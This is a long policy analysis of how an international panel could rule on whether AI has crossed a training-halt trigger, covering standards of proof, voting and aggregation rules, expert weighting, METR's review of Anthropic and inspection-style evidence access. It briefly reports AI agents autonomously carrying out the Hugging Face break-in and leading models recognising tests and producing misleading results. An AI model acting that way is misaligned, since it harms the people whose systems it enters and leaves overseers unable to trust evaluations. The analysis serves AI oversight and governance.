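Courts face a similar problem and solve it with standards of proof, which most people understand better than a ratio of harms. In most civil lawsuits, a claim must be more likely true than not. This standard sets the threshold just above 50% and treats wrongly accepting a claim and wrongly rejecting it as equally bad. It would suit a halt panel only if the agreement's drafters thought a needless halt did as much harm as a missed crossing.

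American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence for more serious matters, such as confining someone to a psychiatric hospital. The courts don't define the phrase numerically, but lawyers often put it at around 75%. Applied to a halt, that threshold implies that a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed crossing. Developers would no doubt prefer this standard. The argument for it is that a halt imposes a certain and immediate loss on particular companies, while the danger is uncertain. But a court that wrongly releases a patient can usually hear the case again, whereas a missed crossing might lead to damage that no later ruling could repair.

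Under the standard at the other end, "cannot rule out", the panel says yes unless the evidence excludes the possibility that the trigger has been met. This places the burden of proof on the developer. Leaving the phrase undefined is dangerous, because scientists can rarely exclude anything completely. IARC's working groups, for example, almost never concluded that an agent probably does not cause cancer. A panel that took "cannot rule out" literally might have to halt training as soon as the agreement came into force. If the agreement defined "ruled out" as a probability below 1%, developers would know what they had to show, and everyone could see that its drafters considered a missed crossing about 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

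### What developers have declared about themselves

Developers have already applied the "cannot rule out" standard to their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and with filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its safety policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do so, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution because, unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out. Two months later OpenAI took the same approach to biological risks with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached the company's threshold.

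The formula helps explain why the companies were willing to be so cautious. A false alarm meant some extra security work for Anthropic and some harmless conversations blocked by its filters, but the company could go on selling the model. With *F* that small, even a low probability justified the safeguards. If the same finding had stopped training, *F* would have been far larger, and Anthropic might have looked much harder for evidence that the model was below the threshold. These declarations are therefore weak evidence that developers would accept "cannot rule out" as the standard for a halt.

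A declaration by Anthropic comes closer to the invented trigger. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI progress, and the threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

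A trigger that includes expected progress changes the question from whether AI has doubled the pace of research to whether it soon will. The panel could then start work before the doubling and finish in time, which would help with the delays that make missed crossings so likely. But a forecast is less certain than a measurement, so the choice of bar would matter even more. Mistakes would also be harder to learn from, because if the panel halted training in expectation of a doubling by March and no doubling came, nobody could tell whether the panel had been wrong or the halt had worked.

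An agreement that includes forecasts should state how far ahead the panel may look. Almost anyone who expects AI to keep improving would agree that it will eventually double the pace of research, so without a time limit the trigger would be met at once. With a limit of, say, three months, the members would estimate the probability that this happens by a particular date, and they could check how accurate their earlier forecasts were in cases that had not led to a halt.

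### Triggers too vague to rule on

A confidence threshold cannot fix a trigger whose terms are unclear. Budescu and his colleagues noticed this problem in an IPCC sentence that said an ocean current was "very unlikely" to undergo "a large abrupt transition". Two readers might disagree because they interpret "very unlikely" differently, or because they have different ideas of what counts as large and abrupt. The researchers advised authors to define an event as precisely as possible before giving it a probability.

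Many proposed limits on AI have not reached that stage. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. It lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do. They include taking actions that "unduly increase its power and influence", helping people in ways that "substantially increase" their ability to design weapons of mass destruction, and autonomously carrying out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

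Experts could argue about whether the Hugging Face break-in crossed the last of these lines, even though the facts are largely settled. OpenAI's agents acted on their own, but the statement does not specify how large a loss must be to count as serious, or what harm counts as equivalent.

Critics of such lists object that a red line should be an identifiable threshold that leads to drastic action when crossed, and that many of the proposed lines have no clear trigger. AI improves gradually at most dangerous tasks, so there may be no natural point at which its help with weapons becomes substantial. AI might already have crossed some of the lines, depending on how they are interpreted.

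A single vague word in a trigger can change the ruling. Suppose the trigger required AI to have "substantially" accelerated research, and every member accepted the earlier example's estimate of 1.6, with a 90% range of 1.2 to 2.0. Assuming a bell curve again, a member who took "substantially" to mean by at least a quarter would put the probability that the trigger had been met at about 92%. A member who took it to mean a doubling would put it at 5%. Under a 50% or 75% bar, they would give opposite rulings even though they agreed on the facts and on how bad each kind of error would be.

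Defenders of red lines answer that a treaty needs only the principle, and that a technical body can define the details later and update them as the science changes. They add that a threshold can be useful even if it is arbitrary. Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft use limits such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, although no natural boundary exists there. This fairly answers the complaint that AI has no natural thresholds. But under such a treaty the technical body would decide what to forbid as well as whether someone had done it, and it should finish its definitions before any panel has to rule on a real model.

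One suggestion is to ban the release of any AI system with a non-trivial probability of killing everyone, and to have an international panel of experts estimate that probability. The event is clear enough, but "non-trivial" is not a specific threshold. One expert might consider a 1 in 1,000 chance trivial and another might consider it monstrous. They would be disagreeing about values, and they were not chosen to make value judgments.

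OpenAI's 2025 safety policy shows that a precise test can also have a drawback, because confirming that it has been met can take months. Under the policy, the company would halt further development at the "critical" level of AI self-improvement until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model could reach that level in either of two ways. The first was to be a superhuman research scientist, which the policy did not reduce to a measurement. The second was to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. A panel could apply the second test using dates and benchmarks, but if "several months" meant three, developers would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before the panel could say yes.

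## How should panel members who disagree reach one ruling?

Even with a precise trigger and an agreed bar, members of a halt panel will often disagree about whether AI has crossed it, so the panel's charter has to state how to combine their views into one ruling. Members could talk until nobody objects, take a majority vote, or require a supermajority such as two-thirds. Or each member could give an estimate, and a statistician could combine them, perhaps giving more weight to members with a better record.

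| Rule | Accuracy | Speed | Power of one obstinate member | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Pools knowledge but can hide doubts | Unpredictable | Can block a ruling | Often only the agreed text |
| Majority vote | Good if members' errors are independent | Fast | Matters only in a close vote | The vote count |
| Supermajority | Fewer false alarms, more missed crossings | Fast | Matters only near the higher threshold | The vote count |
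| Weighted estimates | Good record in other fields | Days, after preparation | Can shift an average, barely moves a median | The spread of estimates |

### How reliable is a vote?

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be more reliable than any of its members. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives his conditions: every member is equally likely to be right, that likelihood is above 50%, and the members' errors are independent of one another. Suppose a halt panel has nine such members, each right 60% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are. The chance that exactly *k* members are right is

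C(9, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(9 − *k*),

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of nine. Adding the results for *k* = 5 to 9 gives 73%. A panel of 41 would be right about 90% of the time. The theorem also works in reverse. If each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority of nine is right 27% of the time, and adding members makes it worse.

A majority of these nine would miss 27% of real crossings and raise a false alarm in 27% of the cases where there was no crossing. Requiring more or fewer votes for a halt reduces one error and increases the other:

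| Votes needed to halt, out of nine | Missed crossings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 52% | 10% |
| 5 | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | 10% | 52% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 77% |

A unanimity rule would make the panel almost useless as an alarm. Even if each of nine members were right 80% of the time, and judged independently, all nine would recognise a real crossing only 13% of the time. Members of a real panel would discuss the evidence first, so they would agree more often, but some of that agreement would come from doubters giving way. If the halt agreement instead let training continue only when the panel ruled unanimously that the trigger had not been met, one obstinate member could keep a developer from training.

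Requiring more votes for a halt has much the same effect as raising the probability at which members vote yes, so drafters should set the two thresholds together. If each member votes yes only at a probability of 75% or more, and a halt also needs six votes, the panel will be more reluctant to halt than either figure suggests.

### Shared evidence and uneven expertise

Condorcet's result depends heavily on members' errors being independent, which a secret ballot does not guarantee. Members who never discuss the case can still make the same mistake because they read the same documents or learned the same methods.

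Suppose all nine members rely on one developer's records. The records are sound two times in three, and each member then reads them correctly 80% of the time. When the records mislead, each member is right only 20% of the time. Each member is right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 66% of the time, compared with 73% if the members' errors were independent. Adding members cannot raise this above 67%, because that is how often the records are sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this limit on group accuracy.

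The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach relied on METR's report, which relied on OpenAI's transcripts. Another 40 members could have caught a misreading of that report, but not an omission in the transcripts. A second set of records, or a second team of testers using different methods, would probably improve accuracy more than a larger panel would.

Adding members can even make a panel's rulings less accurate if the new members know less than the others. If three specialists are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 90% of the time. If six generalists who are each right 55% of the time join with equal votes, the majority is right only 81% of the time. A broad panel like the UN's could therefore leave a narrow technical ruling to a few of its members. But nobody knows beforehand who is right 80% of the time, and a small group of specialists is more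 likely to share the same blind spots.

Discussion makes panel members' views more alike, but it also lets them share information, which usually improves their judgement. It can make their judgement worse, for instance when everyone follows a confident early speaker.

### Voting in turn and voting at once

A change in how the FDA's advisory committees vote provides some evidence on this danger. These committees of outside experts advise the FDA, the US drug regulator, on whether to approve new drugs and medical devices. Until August 2007, members voted aloud one after another, explaining their votes as they went. Since then, they have voted at the same time by pressing buttons and explained their votes afterwards.

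*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares 563 committee meetings held between 1999 and 2016. Before the change, about 45% of votes were unanimous. Afterwards, 26% were, or about 32% after adjusting for differences in the products, questions and members. Some of the unanimous votes before the change probably hid disagreement. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord estimate that around half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if the votes cast before theirs pointed the other way.

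The discussions before the vote also changed. Members covered a wider range of subjects, shared the speaking time more equally and directed more of their questions to one another. This is probably because members who can't see how others vote before casting their own votes have to learn their colleagues' views during the discussion. Statistically, the wider discussions account for just over half of the fall in unanimity.

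The recommendations may also have improved. Among drugs that committees recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of 70 were later withdrawn over safety or effectiveness under the old system, compared with 5 of 145 under the new one. The share that later received a boxed warning, a prominent safety notice on the label, fell from 14 of 43 to 6 of 68. Committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they had not simply become stricter. But every committee switched on the same day, which left no comparison group, and there had been less time for problems with the newer drugs to emerge. With only 11 withdrawals, the difference in withdrawal rates could easily be due to chance.

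Speaking order may matter even when everyone votes at once. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory*, a study of the FDA's panel on heart devices, found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, including at meetings with simultaneous votes. This does not fit simple herding, because later speakers who copied their colleagues would have joined the majority. However, the study covered only split votes, so it could not count the times when conformity made the vote unanimous. A halt panel could vote simultaneously and draw lots for the speaking order, since both take almost no time.

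Even in a simultaneous vote, members may vote against their own beliefs. A member of a nine-person panel who believes that the trigger has been met might reason that one vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. In that case, four competent colleagues must think the trigger has not been met, which is a reason for doubt, so the member votes no. If every member believed the trigger had been met but reasoned this way, the panel would unanimously rule that it had not. This worry is mostly theoretical, because people also care about voting honestly, and requiring members to explain their votes should strengthen that motive.

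### When the parts and the whole conflict

Members can all vote honestly and still produce a contradiction. A panel might split the invented trigger into two questions: whether the pace has doubled, and whether AI caused the speed-up. Suppose the nine members answer as follows:

| Members | Has the pace doubled? | Did AI cause the speed-up? | Has the trigger been met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
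| 4–6 | Yes | No | No |
| 7–9 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 6–3 | Yes, 6–3 | No, 6–3 |

Members 4 to 6 accept that the doubling happened but attribute it to new chips and staff. Members 7 to 9 think that AI caused a speed-up, but one smaller than a doubling. Each member's views are consistent, yet a majority accepts each part of the trigger and a majority rejects the trigger as a whole. Training therefore stops if the charter requires a vote on each part, but continues if it requires a single vote on the whole trigger.

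Adding a third question can make the conflict worse. Suppose the panel must also decide whether the developer's records are reliable, and each group of three members answers no to a different question. Each question then gets a yes by six votes to three. A panel that ruled by voting on each question would order a halt, although all nine members think the trigger has not been met.

This problem is called the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that it extends beyond majority voting. They required that a procedure for turning individual answers into group answers work for any combination of views that individuals can consistently hold, count all members equally, and treat every question in the same way. No procedure that meets all three conditions can guarantee that the group answers every question, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever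 follows from its own answers.

A charter therefore has to give something up. It could give up equality by letting the chair settle any conflict between the votes on the parts and the vote on the whole, much as WHO's Director-General can decide when a committee is split. Or it could rely on the members' views fitting a single ranking from most sceptical to most alarmed. If the yes votes on every question all come from one end of that ranking, the majority's answers will be consistent because they match the middle member's. The members in the example can't be ranked this way, since members 4 to 6 are sceptical about the cause and members 7 to 9 about the pace.

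The panel could also require a large enough supermajority. For three linked questions (the two parts and the whole), List and Pettit give a threshold of more than two-thirds, which is seven of the nine members. If seven accept each part, at least five must accept both, so the panel could never order a halt against the wishes of most of its members. But neither side might have seven votes on a statement, and a developer would benefit from every such deadlock because training would continue.

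The remaining option is to treat the questions differently. The panel can vote on the parts and derive the ruling from them, or vote only on the whole. The choice affects how often training stops. When a trigger requires every part to be true, any majority for the whole is also a majority for each part, so voting on the parts can add halts but never prevent them. When either of two conditions is enough, as in OpenAI's 2025 test for "critical" self-improvement, the effect reverses. On a panel of nine, four members might think that only the first condition holds and two that only the second does. Six members then believe the trigger has been met, but neither condition has a majority, so voting on the parts would not halt training.

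Voting on the parts suits a panel whose members are better at judging the separate questions than the overall one. It also means that the published reasons support the ruling. After a vote on the whole, the panel in the table would have to explain why training could continue when most members thought the pace had doubled and most thought AI was the cause. However, whoever divides the trigger into parts can influence the result, so the charter should fix the division before anyone knows how the members would vote.

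A panel that uses probabilities instead of votes can still reach an answer that none of its members holds. Suppose one member puts the chance that the pace of research has doubled at 90%, and the chance that AI would be the cause of a doubling at 10%. Another gives 10% and 90%. Each of them believes there is a 9% chance that the trigger has been met. If the panel averages their answers to each question and multiplies the results, it gets 50% × 50%, or 25%. The simplest remedy is to ask every member how much faster research is going because of AI, since that is what the trigger is about.

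### Collecting estimates step by step

Structured expert elicitation is a formal way to collect and combine such estimates. In the Delphi method, experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their answers over one or more rounds. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015), a review of the method's use, describes reduced social pressure as a major strength.

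The IDEA protocol adds a discussion. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, describe how it works, and a halt panel could follow the same steps:

1. Each member studies the evidence and makes a private estimate.
2. The members see one another's estimates and discuss why they differ.
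3. Each member privately makes a final estimate.
4. An analyst combines the final estimates, usually with equal weights.

For each quantity, members give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and their best estimate, then state how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. A member might put the speed-up from AI between 1.2 and 2.4, with a best estimate of 1.7 and 80% confidence in the range. Asking in this order makes people less overconfident than asking for a range at a fixed level of confidence.

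Panel members don't have to persuade each other. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol to assess emerging issues, kept the scores anonymous in both rounds and sought no consensus beyond a shared understanding of terms. The process can run by email, so a panel that already had its evidence could probably finish within days. Groups of 5 to 12 people get most of the benefit. Hemming and colleagues also note that age, experience and reputation among peers rarely predict who will do best, which is a problem for any panel that picks its members by eminence.

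### Weighting experts by their record

The American mathematician Roger Cooke proposed a way to find out which experts do best. In his "classical model", experts answer the questions of interest and, usually, 10 to 15 test questions from their field. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, the experts give a middle estimate and a range they are 90% sure contains the truth.

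The analyst scores the answers in two ways. Statistical accuracy measures whether the ranges are as reliable as the expert claims. Over ten questions, about one true value should fall outside an expert's 90% ranges. If four do, the expert is probably overconfident, because four or more misses would happen only about 1.3% of the time if the ranges were reliable. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, since a very wide range will almost always contain the true value. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight.

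The weight given to each member's estimate can change the ruling. Suppose one member puts the chance that the trigger has been met at 5% and another puts it at 60%. With equal weights, the panel's estimate is 32.5%. If the first member did much better on the test questions and gets 80% of the weight, the estimate is 16%. If the threshold for a halt is 20%, training would stop under equal weights but continue under performance weights.

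The method of averaging matters even more. Suppose one member is 90% sure that the speed-up is between 1.0 and 1.4, and another is 90% sure that it is between 2.2 and 2.6. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 1.6 to 2.0, which implies only a 5% chance that the speed-up exceeds 2.0. But the first member thinks this is almost impossible and the second thinks it is almost certain, so the average of their probabilities is about 50%. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call averaging the ranges a common and "rather severe mistake". A halt panel's charter should prohibit averaging ranges.

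In their food safety example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The experts' middle estimates averaged 533, but when the analysts combined the experts' full ranges as probabilities, the middle of the result was close to 200, whether or not they weighted the experts by performance.

### Does weighting work?

The best way to test performance weights is to set them using some of the test questions and check them on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017) did this for 33 studies conducted between 2006 and 2015 in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. When they used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that one-sided would occur about one time in 1,000. By 2020 the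 collection had grown to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights were ahead in 42 of the studies.

The gain came from narrower ranges, not more reliable ones. On questions not used to set the weights, the weighted combinations averaged 0.43 for statistical accuracy, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly reliable assessor would average 0.5. The difference is small, but it matters to a halt panel, whose ruling may depend on the edge of the range. If weighting wrongly narrowed the range in the earlier example of a 1.6-fold speed-up, the 5% chance of a doubling would fall almost to zero and the panel might miss a crossing.

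The evidence also comes largely from the model's inventor, and the comparisons use the same score that the weights are designed to improve. Earlier checks gave mixed results. Clemen found performance weights ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that these checks were unfair to weighting because they left out one question at a time. Leaving out a question that an expert answered well lowers that expert's weight in the test on that question.

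In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Bolger and Rowe (2015) doubted that unequal weights bring any significant benefit, because expertise is so hard to measure. Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same main title, pointed to the extensive public data on how experts had performed. Those data answer part of the objection, because when Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel, they could not reproduce the differences between good and bad experts. The differences were therefore not just luck, but this does not show that someone who does well on test questions will do well on a different kind of question. Hemming and colleagues, who applied the classical model to forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, concluded that performance weights can help but are not guaranteed to.

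The main difficulty with performance weights for AI is finding test questions that resemble the real question and have answers that arrive soon. A halt panel could ask its members to predict how much longer a developer's engineers will take to do a set of tasks next month without AI than with it. A member might predict this well and still misjudge whether AI has sped up the whole research process. Members with contacts at the developer might also know the answers in advance. It would be sensible to start with equal weights, ask test questions from the beginning, and switch to performance weights only if they prove better.

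A panel that averages estimates also has to guard against extreme answers. Suppose the bar for a halt is 4.8%, as in an earlier example. Eight members put the probability at 3%, and the ninth, who wants a halt, says 100%. The average is almost 14%, so one person has stopped the training. A member who wants to prevent a halt has much less power, because if the other eight say 6% and the ninth says zero, the average is still 5.3%. The median, which is the middle answer of the nine, would prevent both kinds of manipulation, but it can ignore a large minority. If five members say 1% and four say 60%, the median is 1% and the average is 27%.

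### When experts do not share a model

A split like the last one may mean that the members have different theories of how AI research works. Researchers call it deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on a model of what they are judging, or on the probabilities that follow from it.

Two members of a halt panel might accept the same records and still disagree about how much AI speeds up research. One believes that the supply of chips limits research, because every new idea needs an experiment, so faster coding multiplies the pace by only 1.3. The other believes that AI also picks better experiments, so each chip achieves more, and puts the factor at 3. Their average is 2.15, just above the threshold, although neither thinks the true figure is near 2. More discussion might not bring them closer, and better test scores would not show which theory holds for a new generation of models.

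AI experts disagree at this level. The International AI Safety Report considers several futures plausible, and they differ partly in whether AI speeds up AI research. The UN panel and its critics accepted the same facts about the Hugging Face breach but explained it differently.

When members disagree because they hold different assumptions, the panel could report each group's estimate, how many members support it and which assumption separates the groups. It should not publish a single average. It could also name an observation that would help settle the disagreement. For example, if chips limit the pace of AI progress, a developer that doubles its number of AI agents without adding chips should see little extra progress. If the pace jumps, chips are probably not the limit. The panel could ask for that comparison before its next ruling.

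One cautious option is for the panel to act on the worst credible estimate, so that training stops if any well-supported theory implies that the trigger has been met. This protects against a missed crossing when the majority has the wrong theory, as the IPCC may have had when it left faster ice loss out of its sea-level figures. But it also gives every member the power to stop training. If there has been no crossing, and each of nine members independently has a 5% chance of concluding that there has, the chance that at least one does so is 37%. On a panel of 40, it is 87%.

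The charter could limit this by counting an estimate as credible only if several members support it. If three of the nine have to agree, the chance of a false alarm falls below 1%. Shared evidence would raise that figure, since three members who trust the same flawed study can make the same mistake. The charter could therefore require the three to rely on more than one source. It could also require them to state what evidence would change their minds, so that an untestable theory could not stop anyone's training.

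Dissenting members should be able to publish their reasons. Developers and governments would then know whether a "no" came from nine members who all saw little danger or from a panel split five to four, and the panel could adopt an objection in later rulings if it turned out to be right. The FDA publishes each member's vote by name, which makes members accountable but also shows companies whom to target. Given how IARC's experts were targeted, a halt panel might do better to publish every estimate and every reason without names.

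## What evidence would the panel see, and who controls it?

Most of the evidence a panel would need to rule on a halt trigger would belong to the developer under review. The IPCC and the UN panel avoid this problem because they mostly summarise published work, and climate scientists can measure sea level without permission from oil companies. But outsiders cannot observe how fast a lab's researchers work or what its unreleased models can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) cannot reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside AI companies.

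A panel whose members have no ties to the industry could still depend on it for evidence. The developer would decide what the members saw, when they saw it and how much they could repeat, and it could stop cooperating after an unwelcome finding.

### Problems with testing from outside

In its July 2026 report, the UN Scientific Panel on AI called methods for evaluating AI "underdeveloped" and the institutions that could assess it independently "embryonic". Most countries cannot inspect or audit the AI systems they use, because the expertise and computing power needed to test them are mainly in the places where companies build AI.

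Developers often choose the evidence as well. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Benchmarks also become less informative once models can do nearly all the tasks, because scores can hardly rise and progress looks slower than it is. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities. A panel that relied on such benchmarks could miss a doubling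 in the pace of research.

The UN panel also warned that leading models are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. Records of a model's ordinary work inside a company may be more reliable, but only the developer has them.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest anyone has come to collecting evidence on the invented trigger. METR had spent only six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. This time it sent a small team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly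 for data analysis.

METR called its access "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic gave it data on the main stages of training, the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, forecasts for a future model, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. But METR did not ask to try those models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

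METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. For models that Anthropic never released, it could use the date when most employees got access. According to Mowshowitz, adding the latest of these internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

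| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the result, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The overall judgement also drew on evidence that the public cannot see, and METR's team was not unanimous.

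METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. One Anthropic researcher told METR that AI let people try many more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that their own work had sped up about twelvefold on average. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, so staff's own work can speed up twelvefold while the overall pace only doubles.

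### Could a panel have ruled on this evidence?

If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it by a factor of

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8,

so the best estimate falls just short of the invented trigger. For AI's part to reach two, the total pace would have to rise 2.25-fold.

METR did not attach a probability to its range of 1.3 to 3. Suppose, for illustration, that it was 90% sure the true figure lay in that range, with 2 in the middle and a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the trigger had been met then depends on AI's share:

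| AI's share of the acceleration | Total acceleration needed | Chance that the trigger had been met |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.67 times | 13% |
| 80% | 2.25 times | 32% |
| 100% | 2 times | 50% |

A panel could have ruled on this evidence if its agreement had specified how probable a crossing must be to halt training. Training would have continued under the "clear and convincing" standard of about 75%, but stopped under the 4.8% threshold, which treats a missed crossing as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. With a threshold in between, such as 20%, the ruling would have depended on AI's share, which was METR's least certain number.

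The panel would also have had to accept benchmark scores as a measure of research. The benchmarks cover tasks with clear answers, and METR was unsure how closely the scores track wider abilities.

METR published on 5 November, 85 days after starting work, barely within the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed waiting. At double its old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than five months.

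Access to internal documents could also have changed the ruling. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A panel that had read only the public version would have been too confident in ruling that the threshold had not been crossed.

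### Could it have published its reasons?

METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The cuts included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow future research. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A halt panel should take that reason seriously, since publishing a faster research method could help another developer cross the threshold. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, so the company under review should not decide how much to withhold.

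METR had some protection, because it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It revealed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions might affect METR's future access to companies. A halt panel should have at least the same right to describe what is missing, and its access should not depend on the developer's goodwill.

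Even a parliamentary committee has not yet seen the full report. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for it on 27 November. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy was no reason to withhold a confidential copy from a committee, and asked for one by 11 December.

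A panel in METR's position could have published its ruling, its probability estimate and a list of the kinds of evidence behind them, but competitors ordered to stop could not have checked the reasoning. The agreement could instead let a few outside reviewers, chosen by neither the panel nor the developer, read the full reasons in confidence. These reviewers could also settle disputes over redactions.

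### How chemical weapons inspectors get evidence

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has much stronger powers. Countries that join the Chemical Weapons Convention agree in advance to inspections, so inspectors do not have to negotiate a right of entry with each factory. At a routine inspection, the site's staff normally take the samples while the inspectors watch, and the site may keep duplicates. Inspectors who investigate an alleged attack may collect samples themselves. If samples leave the site for analysis, at least two designated laboratories must examine them, and these laboratories have to keep passing proficiency tests.

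The system can be quick. In March 2018, OPCW inspectors collected samples in Salisbury, England, after a nerve agent attack on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. Within three weeks, they reported that the laboratories had confirmed Britain's identification of the agent.

Parts of this procedure would transfer well to AI models:

| Chemical inspection | Equivalent for an AI model | How well it fits |
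|---|---|---|
| A sample of the substance | A copy of the model, or access to run it | Copies are identical, but a thief could steal one that leaves the developer |
| Seals and custody records | A digital fingerprint of the model's files | Shows that two teams tested the same files, but not that the developer uses that version |
| Two designated laboratories | Two qualified test teams | Useful, but results vary with the tools and instructions each team gives the model |
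| Control samples with known contents | Models with known abilities | Shows whether a team's tests can detect the ability |
| Reference data for identifying a chemical | An agreed test for each dangerous capability | Mostly missing |

The biggest difference between chemical analysis and AI testing is that AI testing lacks reference data. Two competent laboratories can compare a substance with the known pattern for a nerve agent, but no such pattern exists for an AI model's ability to take over a company's network. Two test teams could therefore disagree about a model without either having made a mistake.

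The invented trigger is harder still, because the pace of research is not a property of any single model. The nearest thing to a sample would be research projects that the panel picks at random from the developer's records. Two teams could then separately estimate how long each project would have taken without AI. Random selection would prevent the developer from offering only convenient cases, though the developer could still leave projects out of the records.

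OPCW inspectors can also protect trade secrets by setting their software to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so they learn little about a company's other products. A halt panel could similarly run an agreed program on the developer's computers and take away only the resulting figures. Its staff would need a way to check that the program had received complete data.

Treaty rights do not guarantee prompt access. After the alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, on 7 April 2018, OPCW inspectors took two weeks to reach the first site. Chemical traces can survive such a delay, but a developer could delete its records in minutes. The agreement would have to require developers to preserve their records from the start.

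### Four ways to get access

| Source of evidence | Speed | Secrecy | Dependence on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing access rights | Days, if records arrive regularly | The panel must protect many companies' secrets | Lower, but the developer still creates the records |
| The panel's own test staff | Days or weeks once they know the systems | The same people may see competitors' secrets | Moderate, since they need access and explanations |
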